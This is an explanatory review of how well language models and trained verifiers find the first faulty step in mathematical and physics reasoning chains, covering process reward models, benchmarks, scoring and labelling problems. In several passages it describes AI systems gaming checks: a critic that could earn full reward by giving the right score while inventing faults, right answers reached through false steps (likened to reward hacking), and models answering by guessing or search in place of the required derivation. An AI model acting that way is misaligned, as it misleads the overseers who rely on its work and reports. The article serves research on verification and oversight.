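# How reliably general-purpose language models find errors in step-by-step reasoning

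## What is a step-level verifier, and why check steps instead of answers?

A step-level verifier reads a worked solution and judges its individual steps, usually to identify the first one that is wrong. Most of these solutions come from language models, which tend to give better answers when they write out their working. A verifier can then check that working for mistakes. The verifier may be a person, a model trained specially for checking, or a general-purpose language model given only an instruction to find the error. Research has concentrated on mathematics, where experts can often agree on whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes checking as a growing bottleneck now that AI systems write long and difficult proofs.

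A solution written out as a sequence of steps is a reasoning chain. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a paragraph, and the first error is the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 chains in which mathematicians had marked the first error or found none. One chain answers this problem: find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote it. In outline, counting from 0, it runs:

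- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°, so adding or subtracting 360° changes nothing.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

By this point the chain has turned cos 568° into cos 28°, which points to n = 28. Steps 0 and 1 are correct. Step 2 is the first error, and it is easy to miss because the step correctly says that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180° but gives the wrong formula for that symmetry. The correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), whereas cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2. The correct symmetry gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so the answer is n = 152.

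Step 3 is fine in isolation, since cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°, but it starts from the wrong quantity. Zheng and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error because it is debatable whether a later step that applies valid algebra to a false premise should count as correct. However, stopping there can miss a more serious error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the error that invalidates the argument, so their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

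### Right answers from wrong steps

Comparing the cosine chain's answer, 28, with the known answer shows that the chain failed. This outcome check is easy enough for a short program, but it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A step-level verifier checks the process instead, by judging the steps themselves.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback for training models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Models that learned from final answers alone got about as many answers wrong as models that learned to imitate written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). The difference was larger in "trace errors", which the researchers counted whenever a chain of reasoning reached the right answer through at least one wrong step. Among models that had seen only a handful of worked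 solutions, the best one rewarded for final answers made trace errors in 12.4% of its right-answer chains. The rate was 3.8% for a model that had learned from worked solutions and then from feedback on each step. The 12.4% figure is rough, and could be as low as 2.1% if both human raters had to object or as high as 22.8% if only one did.

Zheng and colleagues took chains with correct final answers from GSM8K and three harder collections, and counted how many contained a flawed step. Flawed chains were common on the harder problems.

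| Source of problems | Level | Right-answer chains | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Twelve open models from 2024, all in the Qwen and Llama families, wrote these chains, so the percentages describe models that newer ones have surpassed. But no model was notably worse than the others, and the share rose with difficulty for all of them. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap on Olympiad-level inequalities, where accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when judges examined every step as well as the answer. Even o1, an early reasoning model (a general-purpose model trained to think at length before it answers), scored below 10% on that stricter test.

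For newer models, the rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers depends on which errors one counts. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection built to be hard for current systems. Of the 154 chains that reached the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Eight of these had a mistake in an exploratory branch or one that the chain later repaired, seven had a false side remark, and seven had a slip in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged. In only two did the argument for the answer fail. One of those two questions asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is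 a different quantity from frequency. These counts are not exactly comparable with the ProcessBench ones, because the subject is different and the physicists did not treat a merely missing justification as an error.

A larger problem is that a correct answer doesn't show whether a solution did the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for answers that models had reached by guessing, partial enumeration or numerical search instead of derivation. In one case, a model asked to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product estimated their size from the sixth root and tried nearby primes until a set multiplied out correctly. Such shortcuts accounted for 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Among answers that earned credit on the harder problems, the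 share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. The panel of models that flagged shortcuts agreed with human experts on only about three-quarters of solutions, and it missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. These figures measure something different from the share of chains with a false step. Every line of the prime search may be true, so a verifier that looks only for false statements could pass it.

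Checking the final answer is no help with proofs. The problem states the conclusion in advance, so any attempt can end with it, and the only way to tell whether a proof is valid is to check its steps.

### The kinds of verifier

The easiest verifier to set up is a prompted critic, a general-purpose language model instructed to check a chain. It takes in the problem and the chain, with the paragraphs numbered, and returns a written critique followed by the number of the first faulty paragraph, or −1 if it finds none. It has not been trained for this task. Zheng and colleagues gave the cosine chain to QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024. In its critique, the model accepted the reduction to 208°, then tested the symmetry claim at θ = 30° and got opposite signs. It stated the correct identity and gave 2 as the first faulty paragraph.

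The other language-model verifiers are trained verifiers. The best-known type is the process reward model, or PRM, a model trained to score each step of a chain. A scalar PRM outputs only numbers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one at OpenAI from GPT-4. It takes in a problem and a solution and returns, after each step, a probability that the step is correct. Its training data, PRM800K, consists of about 800,000 labels that people assigned to the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. (Other scalar PRMs learn from labels that software estimates automatically.) To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the probabilities together:

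score = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁

Suppose such a model assigned 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 to the four cosine steps above. The score would be about 0.06, and a threshold of, say, 0.5 would flag step 2 as the first error, without any explanation of what was wrong with it.

A generative PRM writes an analysis before it gives its verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these stages "think" and "judge". The input is again a problem and a solution, or the opening part of one, and the output is a passage of reasoning with a verdict on each step. A program can still extract a number by reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct". In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues started with a reasoning model and trained it as a generative PRM on only 1,000 examples, containing about 8,000 step labels. To make the examples, they prompted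 QwQ-32B-Preview to critique solutions from PRM800K and kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step.

Developers can also train a critic by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many critiques and receives higher numerical rewards for better ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that takes a problem, a proof and a marking rubric, then lists the proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. They trained it on model-written proofs that mathematicians had scored on the same scale. A critique in the right format received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s the mathematicians'. Under this formula, a critic could receive the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. To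 prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its grade. By the second model's grading, the quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Kong and colleagues likewise rewarded their critic for agreeing with experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, using about 2,000 expert annotations.

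These categories overlap. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons in writing before ruling on individual steps, so the judge is also a generative PRM. The verifier of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is also a hybrid. On a flawed proof, most of its reward depends on the share of sound steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of flawed steps it labels incorrect. Labeling every step correct earns none of this part of the reward, because the second share is then zero.

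The labels for that verifier came from Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that also checks the proofs. Lean takes in a theorem and a proof, both in code, and either accepts them or returns an error message with the position of the failure and the command that caused it. A small program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules, none of them learned from data. This gives a far stronger guarantee than any language model offers, but the guarantee covers only the code. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIProver* that Lean can certify that a formal proof is valid and has no gaps, but not that the formal theorem means the same as the original one or that the formal proof follows the original reasoning. Lean's own language reference includes the same caveat about the theorem's meaning.

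Translating a step into Lean can hide an error in it. Step 2 of the cosine chain has no valid Lean proof as written, because the identity is false, but a human or machine translator might write 360° where the chain has 180°, and the code would then pass. Lean can also reject the code for a sound step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues paired each sentence of a proof with a line of Lean and had Claude Opus 5 review steps whose Lean line had failed. Where the fault seemed to lie in the formal code, the model rated 77% to 93% of the ordinary-language steps sound, and the researchers discarded those proofs. Even in the two largest classes of apparently mathematical error, it rated 13 steps in 30 sound.

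### What step checking is for

One use of a step-level verifier is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many attempts at the same problem and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of a representative set of MATH problems this way. On recent mathematics and science exam questions, with 100 candidates for each, their PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. These tests checked only final answers, so they show that judging steps helps find correct answers, but not that the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound.

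A verifier can also supply the training signal for the model that writes the solutions. In his survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) treats this as the most thoroughly explored use of reward models. Rewarding only right answers would have reinforced all 259 of the flawed Omni-MATH chains counted in ProcessBench, which suggests why the signal should cover the steps. Proofs have no final answer to reward, so Shao and colleagues used their critic's score as the reward for a proof-writing model. They also used verification to select proofs, having the trained model refine a pool of candidates until one passed all of the model's 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Human experts who marked the results credited the model with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

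A verifier's mistakes harm both uses. It can accept a flawed step or solution (a false acceptance), which in training rewards bad reasoning. It can also reject a sound one (a false rejection), which may do little harm in best-of-N if another good candidate remains.

The third use is oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Uesato and colleagues singled out trace errors partly for safety reasons, because these errors remain after the easy check on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues compare them to reward hacking, in which a system produces an acceptable result by an unacceptable route. In their physics data, a rule that compared each final answer with the true one would have reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and on flawed chains) of 0.888, but would have caught none of the 24 chains that reached a right answer through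 a false step. Those were ordinary mistakes that no model had learned to hide from a checker.

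## How is the ability to locate an error measured?

Researchers test a step-level verifier by giving it reasoning chains whose errors they already know and comparing its verdicts with the recorded verdicts. Benchmarks differ in what the verifier must return, how they treat steps after a mistake, and how they turn verdicts into a score. These choices can change the same model's score by 20 points.

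### Three tasks

In the most detailed task, the verifier labels every step as correct or incorrect. In the first-error task, it names the earliest faulty step or reports that there is none. In the whole-solution task, it only decides whether the entire chain is sound. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses all three tasks on the same collection of Olympiad solutions. For the cosine chain above, the correct answers under its rules would be "yes, yes, no, no" for the steps, 2 for the first error (counting from 0), and "incorrect" for the whole solution.

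A list of step labels also answers the other two questions, since the first "no" marks the first error and any "no" means the solution is wrong. Pandit and colleagues derived their whole-solution verdicts this way, but for the first-error task they prompted critics for a single number, as Zheng and colleagues had done for ProcessBench. When they instead read the first error off the step labels, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by about 10 points and that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell by about 12. Two first-error scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts were similar.

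The whole-solution task is easier to pass than the first-error task because a verifier can reject a flawed chain for the wrong reason. For example, a verifier that objected only to step 1 of the cosine chain would pass the whole-solution task but fail the first-error task. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it marked at least one as wrong in 94% of the flawed Hard2Verify solutions, but when prompted only for the first error, it identified the correct one in only 63%.

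Which step counts as the error also depends on how the solution was divided. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into many fragments while others put several deductions in one paragraph, so they used the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to redraw the paragraph breaks. A step can still contain several claims. In one grade-school problem from ProcessBench, neighbors put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, then take a third of them, paint those white and put them back. Step 1 of the solution correctly works out that 6 flamingos are now white and 12 are still pink, but then adds the two numbers and reports 18 pink ones. The whole paragraph counts as the first error, so a critic that returns "1" gets full credit whichever sentence it objected to.

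### What counts as wrong after the first error

ProcessBench labels stop at the first error, so annotators don't have to judge steps like step 3 of the cosine chain. Pandit and colleagues label later steps too, and they count anything derived from a mistake as wrong. In an example from their instructions, one step has 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8. The second step is marked incorrect, even though 3 + 5 is 8. This is stricter than the "error carried forward" rule in many school exams, which gives credit for sound working on a wrong earlier result. If a proof omits a case, there may be no faulty sentence to mark, so their annotators mark the last step as incorrect.

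Under this rule, one early error can make most of a solution incorrect. Of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify, 780 are labeled incorrect, but these are not 780 separate mistakes. A verifier that finds the first error can get many of the later labels right by tracking which steps depend on it, and one that misses it will usually get those labels wrong.

Other researchers label the steps after an error differently. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a step after an error still counts as correct if it only restates the situation coherently, but not if it uses the error to reach a conclusion. If a chain wrongly reports a dog's bark and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, both steps are incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) covers chains in which a model goes back and corrects itself. It labels a step incorrect if the step builds on a mistake,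 and correct if the step repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, meaning the chain up to a given point. Once an error appears, every prefix from that point on is wrong, however the chain continues. Suppose the cosine chain had a further step that withdrew the false identity and correctly derived 152. *Beyond the First Error* would label that step correct, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* would still label every prefix from step 2 onward wrong.

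In VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests verification, Kong and colleagues record the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. One proof tries to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Experts marked step 5 as recoverable because it mixes up two sign conventions, which a small correction would fix. They marked step 9 as fatal. It concludes that the circle must be the minimum because the proof's equations allow no other candidate, but it doesn't prove that a minimum exists. If a first-error benchmark had labeled step 5 as the error, a critic that reported only step 9 would have received no credit.

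Kong and colleagues label recoverable errors separately and say that they do not necessarily invalidate a proof, but they count a proof as correct only if it contains no errors, recoverable or not. If a proof's only fault is a slip in notation, a critic that reports no errors therefore scores zero on it.

### Balanced accuracy and balanced F1

The simplest score is the percentage of verdicts that are right, but this is misleading when a benchmark contains many more flawed items than sound ones. The percentages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that 42 of their 200 solutions are sound and 158 are flawed. On the whole-solution task, a checker that rejected everything would be right 79% of the time. Most researchers therefore measure accuracy on sound items, *s*, and accuracy on flawed items, *f*, separately, and then combine them:

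balanced accuracy = (s + f) / 2

balanced F1 = 2sf / (s + f)

A verifier that is right on 90% of sound items and 60% of flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 and a balanced F1 of (2 × 90 × 60) / (90 + 60) = 72. The two scores differ more as the gap between the verifier's accuracy on sound and flawed items widens. A verifier that accepts everything is right on 100% of sound items and 0% of flawed ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50 but its balanced F1 is 0. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came close to this on the first-error task in Hard2Verify, with a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and a balanced F1 of 2.5.

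Zheng and colleagues call the second formula "F1", and papers that use ProcessBench still do, including *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The ordinary F1 score instead combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed items that the verifier flags). *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores, one for sound steps and one for flawed steps, with weights chosen to widen the differences between the tested models' scores. PRMBench and ProcessBench scores are therefore not directly comparable, even when both are 65.

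Even the same formula can measure different abilities, depending on what counts as a correct response to a flawed item. In ProcessBench, the verifier has to name the exact step. Yeadon and colleagues count a flawed chain as caught if the verifier flags it at all, and they report separately how often the flag landed before, on or after the first error. VerifierBench has two versions of its score. The "rough" version checks only whether the critic accepted or rejected the proof. In the stricter version, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the critique with the experts' notes. Rejecting a flawed proof for essentially the right reasons earns 1 point, or 0.75 if the critique finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false complaints. Rejecting it for mostly wrong reasons still earns 0.5. The grading model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, which is plausible even for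 a weak verifier because the model is given the experts' notes.

Both balanced scores treat false acceptances and false rejections as equally bad and ignore how common errors are in practice, so they are less informative than the two separate accuracies. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 solutions are flawed. A verifier with accuracies of 90% on sound solutions and 60% on flawed ones would miss 40 flawed solutions and wrongly reject 90 sound ones. A verifier with the two accuracies swapped would miss only 10 flawed solutions but wrongly reject 360 sound ones. Both would have a balanced F1 of 72.

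Scalar PRMs also need a threshold, the score below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues tuned it on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench for the PRMs that needed one. Pandit and colleagues tuned it on 100 solutions from Hard2Verify and found that the choice considerably affected the results. The percentages they report for most of the PRMs are consistent with a set of 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, so the PRMs were apparently scored on only half of the benchmark. Even the 42 sound solutions used for the prompted critics are few. If a verifier accepts 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 12 points, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

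### What random guessing would score

Pandit and colleagues compare their results with a verifier that guesses at random, which they define as one that is right on half of the sound items and half of the flawed ones. Such a verifier scores 50 on both measures. This baseline makes sense for labelling steps and for judging whole solutions, since both are choices between two options.

The first-error task has many more possible answers. Solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps, so a verifier that guesses uniformly among the steps and "no error" will be right about one time in ten, which gives it a balanced F1 of about 10. It could do slightly better by adjusting how often it answers "no error". If it gives that answer with probability *p* and otherwise picks a step at random, its accuracy is *p* on sound solutions and about (1 − *p*) / 9.3 on flawed ones. Balanced F1 then peaks at about 12,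 when *p* is roughly a quarter. Favoring the steps where errors are most common could raise the score a little more, but it would still be far below 50.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 37.3 on this task, about three times as high as a uniform guesser could score, although Pandit and colleagues describe it as performing well below random guessing. A balanced accuracy of 50 is still a useful reference point, because a verifier can reach it without reading anything, by answering "no error" every time.

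### How researchers built four benchmarks

The four main benchmarks discussed below differ in who wrote the solutions, where the errors came from and who assigned the labels.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the solutions | Errors | How the labels were set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | 12 open models from 2024 | Natural | Three to five experts per solution; about 30% of solutions discarded |
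| PRMBench | 6,216 items, 83,456 steps | Correct PRM800K solutions, altered by GPT-4o | Injected | By the alterations; people checked 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Natural | One expert annotation and three rounds of review |
| VerifierBench | 888 proofs | Several leading models | Natural, in proofs that divided a verifier | PhD-level experts, who could see models' verdicts |

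For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who first had to pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated over Olympiad solutions when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions but told them to check the model's steps anyway. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed.

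Song and colleagues took solutions that people had marked as fully correct and prompted GPT-4o to rewrite them with particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. A group of 165 items contains only correct solutions, to test whether verifiers accept unfamiliar methods. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked a tenth of the collection and judged the alterations correct and reasonable in over 92% of cases. If that rate holds for the rest, up to 500 items contain an alteration the volunteers would have rejected. About a quarter of the items test for redundant or circular steps. A redundant step may be true, so a verifier that accepts one has not necessarily accepted a mathematical error.

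Hard2Verify is much smaller and took more work per item. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had three leading models of the time solve them. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, and the whole process took over 500 hours. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models.

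To build VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times. They dropped proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied. Experts then annotated these proofs. They were shown model-written assessments and guesses at the first error, but were told not to trust them by default.

### Natural and injected errors

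Researchers who inject errors into sound reasoning know what they changed, can compare the flawed version with the original, and can produce rare kinds of mistake in any quantity. But an injected error may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

One PRMBench item shows how this measurement can go wrong. The problem is to compute the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8), but GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines. The labels mark the detour as wrong from step 8 (counting from 1), where it begins. But the formula quoted in step 9 is a true identity, and the first false equation comes only at step 12, which replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8) with 2 · 1 · √2/2. A verifier that accepted steps 9 to 11 because their mathematics is right would lose credit. The solution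 then reaches the correct value, 1/8, and ends by remarking that "the mistake didn't change the value". A solver who had not noticed the error would be unlikely to write that, and a verifier could infer from it that the solution contains an error.

The best direct comparisons of natural and injected errors come from computer code. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code for digital circuits. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%), which other language models had written, but only 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). This is probably because an injected bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers rejected correct code at nearly the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, since the correct code was the same.

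*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a larger gap in a system that turns questions into database queries and holds back answers it rates as unreliable. When researchers planted errors of the kinds its language-model judge checks for, the system held back 70% to 90% of them, but it held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. This comparison is less well controlled, because the planted and real errors were of different kinds and the system already held back over a third of the answers before anyone planted errors in them.

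Neither experiment involved mathematics, so the gap may be a different size there. It probably runs in the same direction, though, so detection rates on PRMBench are probably optimistic for the kinds of error it covers. ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and VerifierBench do not have this problem.

### Disputed labels and hard cases

Natural errors pose a different problem because experts often disagree about where a chain first goes wrong. In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently mark the same 18 chains. Any two annotators agreed on whether a chain contained an error 86% of the time, but on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighboring steps counted as a match. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a chain tries an approach and then drops it. The researchers decided to count any false claim made along the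 way as an error, but not the abandoned attempt itself.

In the main study, physicists and a pair of debating language models labelled the chains separately. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with the 15% expected by chance. A verifier as good as either group might therefore match the other's label only about half the time. The lead author settled the remaining disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. This reduces bias, but the labels still depend heavily on one person's judgment, especially for the 24 chains with a right answer and a false step, where 16 of the labels came from this process.

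ProcessBench's annotators also often disagreed about where an error was. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained after filtering, the first three annotators all agreed on the location in only 48% of cases, and 27% needed all five annotators. For sound solutions from the same source, the first three agreed 80% of the time. Requiring three matching votes makes the final labels more reliable than any one annotator's, though Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some are probably still wrong, particularly at Olympiad level.

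Discarding solutions made the labels more reliable, but the 30% discarded were not a random sample. They probably included many of the subtlest errors and most ambiguous steps, the cases where a verifier would be most useful. ProcessBench scores therefore probably overstate how well a verifier would do on all the solutions those twelve models wrote. One alternative is to let annotators confer. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, annotators who disagreed saw one another's labels and reasons before labelling the solution again, and the discard rate was about 15%. But their agreement was no longer independent, so a confident annotator could have persuaded others to accept a wrong label.

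Outside help can bias labels in the same way. Reference solutions make annotation faster, but they contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the supplied answers were unphysical or incorrect. An annotator who trusts a wrong answer may look for an error in a sound chain of reasoning. The model-written verdicts shown to the VerifierBench experts carry a similar risk. If the experts relied on them at all, the labels would shift toward model verdicts, and models would appear more accurate than they are.

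Choosing hard cases can push the results in the other direction. Suppose 5% of the labels in a collection are wrong, and a good model gets 10% of the correctly labelled items wrong but disagrees with every wrong label. If researchers keep only the items the model appeared to fail, about a third of those will be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect in image recognition. On benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had got wrong, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that appeared to be mislabelled. Something similar happened with the circuit designs in *RTLReviewBench*. Most models missed one group of bugs 30% to 50% of the time, which looked like a shared weakness until the researchers audited the simulations that had supplied the labels.

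VerifierBench is less exposed to this problem because Kong and colleagues selected proofs before the experts labelled them, choosing those on which a model's own judgments conflicted rather than those on which it disagreed with a label. But experts may well disagree about such proofs too. The selection also makes the benchmark harder than a typical batch of proofs, perhaps most of all for the model used for the selection. That model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, came last of the eleven tested under the stricter scoring, but it is also one of the smaller ones and might have come last on any set of proofs.

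## What did the first tests find, before reasoning models?

Early tests of error-finding, from 2023 and the first half of 2024, mostly used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which were not reasoning models. Those models are now obsolete, and their scores are only of historical interest. The studies still matter because several drew general conclusions about what language models can and cannot do, and some of these conclusions have held up much better than others.

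### Choosing solutions with a process reward model

The step labels in PRM800K, published in May 2023, came from people who knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. "Neutral" covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had reached a wrong answer but still scored highly with their current PRM, because each had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds of labelling. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

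In the final test, the finished PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, which produced the 78.2% success rate reported above. It did better than a verifier trained on final answers at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with more candidates. However, the two training sets were very different. The verifier trained on final answers learned from about ten times as many solutions, which were drawn at random and did not overlap with PRM800K.

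Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions with one of three signals: the PRM's step labels, its verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The PRM's whole-solution verdicts also worked better than answer checks, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final-answer accuracy between training on step feedback and training on outcome feedback, and Lightman and colleagues think scale explains that result. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small amount of step feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better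 only as the amount grew.

This is good evidence for training on steps, but a verifier can choose well among many solutions without reliably judging any one of them. The researchers give examples of mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colors into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per color. There are ten, because Bob now has two balls of the color that Alice chose and can return either. The PRM accepted this step and the resulting answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3.

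### Asking a model to correct itself

Self-correction, in which a model reviews and then revises its own answer, was cheaper than training a PRM. Some early reports showed gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced them to flaws in the experiments.

The most serious flaw was that researchers had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising. A model in this setup can never spoil a right answer, because the process ends as soon as it has one. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains under this rule, then removed it and let the models decide for themselves whether to change anything. Accuracy fell on grade-school math:

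| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

All scores except GPT-3.5-Turbo's come from samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4's drop amounts to 13 questions. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it scored 91.0% after either one or two reviews, a net loss of one question. But no prompt they tried improved the scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo usually kept its first answer, and when it switched, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse.

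Huang and colleagues found a different problem in a task of writing text that had to include certain words. The original experiment had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any self-correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. On grade-school math, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, less than the 88.2% from a simple majority vote over nine independent responses.

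### Finding an error and fixing it

When a model fails to correct itself, it may not have noticed its mistake, or it may have noticed but been unable to repair it. A better verifier could help with the first problem but wouldn't help much with the second. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to repair them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

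The first test used BIG-Bench Mistake, a new collection of 2,186 reasoning chains written by Google's PaLM 2 and labelled with the first error. The problems come from five simple tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. In one chain, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa", but then makes its first error by leaving "hypochlorite" out of the combined list. People without special expertise labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.979, where 1 is complete agreement). A program did most of the labelling for the brackets task. Disputed labels, a serious problem in advanced mathematics, are therefore unlikely to explain the models' low scores.

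The researchers compared three ways of prompting, each with three worked examples. They asked models to read the whole chain and name the first faulty step, to give a yes-or-no verdict on each step in turn, or to reason in writing about each step before giving a verdict. GPT-4 was the best of the five models, with an average accuracy of 39.8% when it read the whole chain, 52.9% when it gave only a verdict on each step, and 43.4% when it reasoned before each verdict. PaLM 2 averaged no more than 25% with any method, and GPT-3.5-Turbo no more than 15%.

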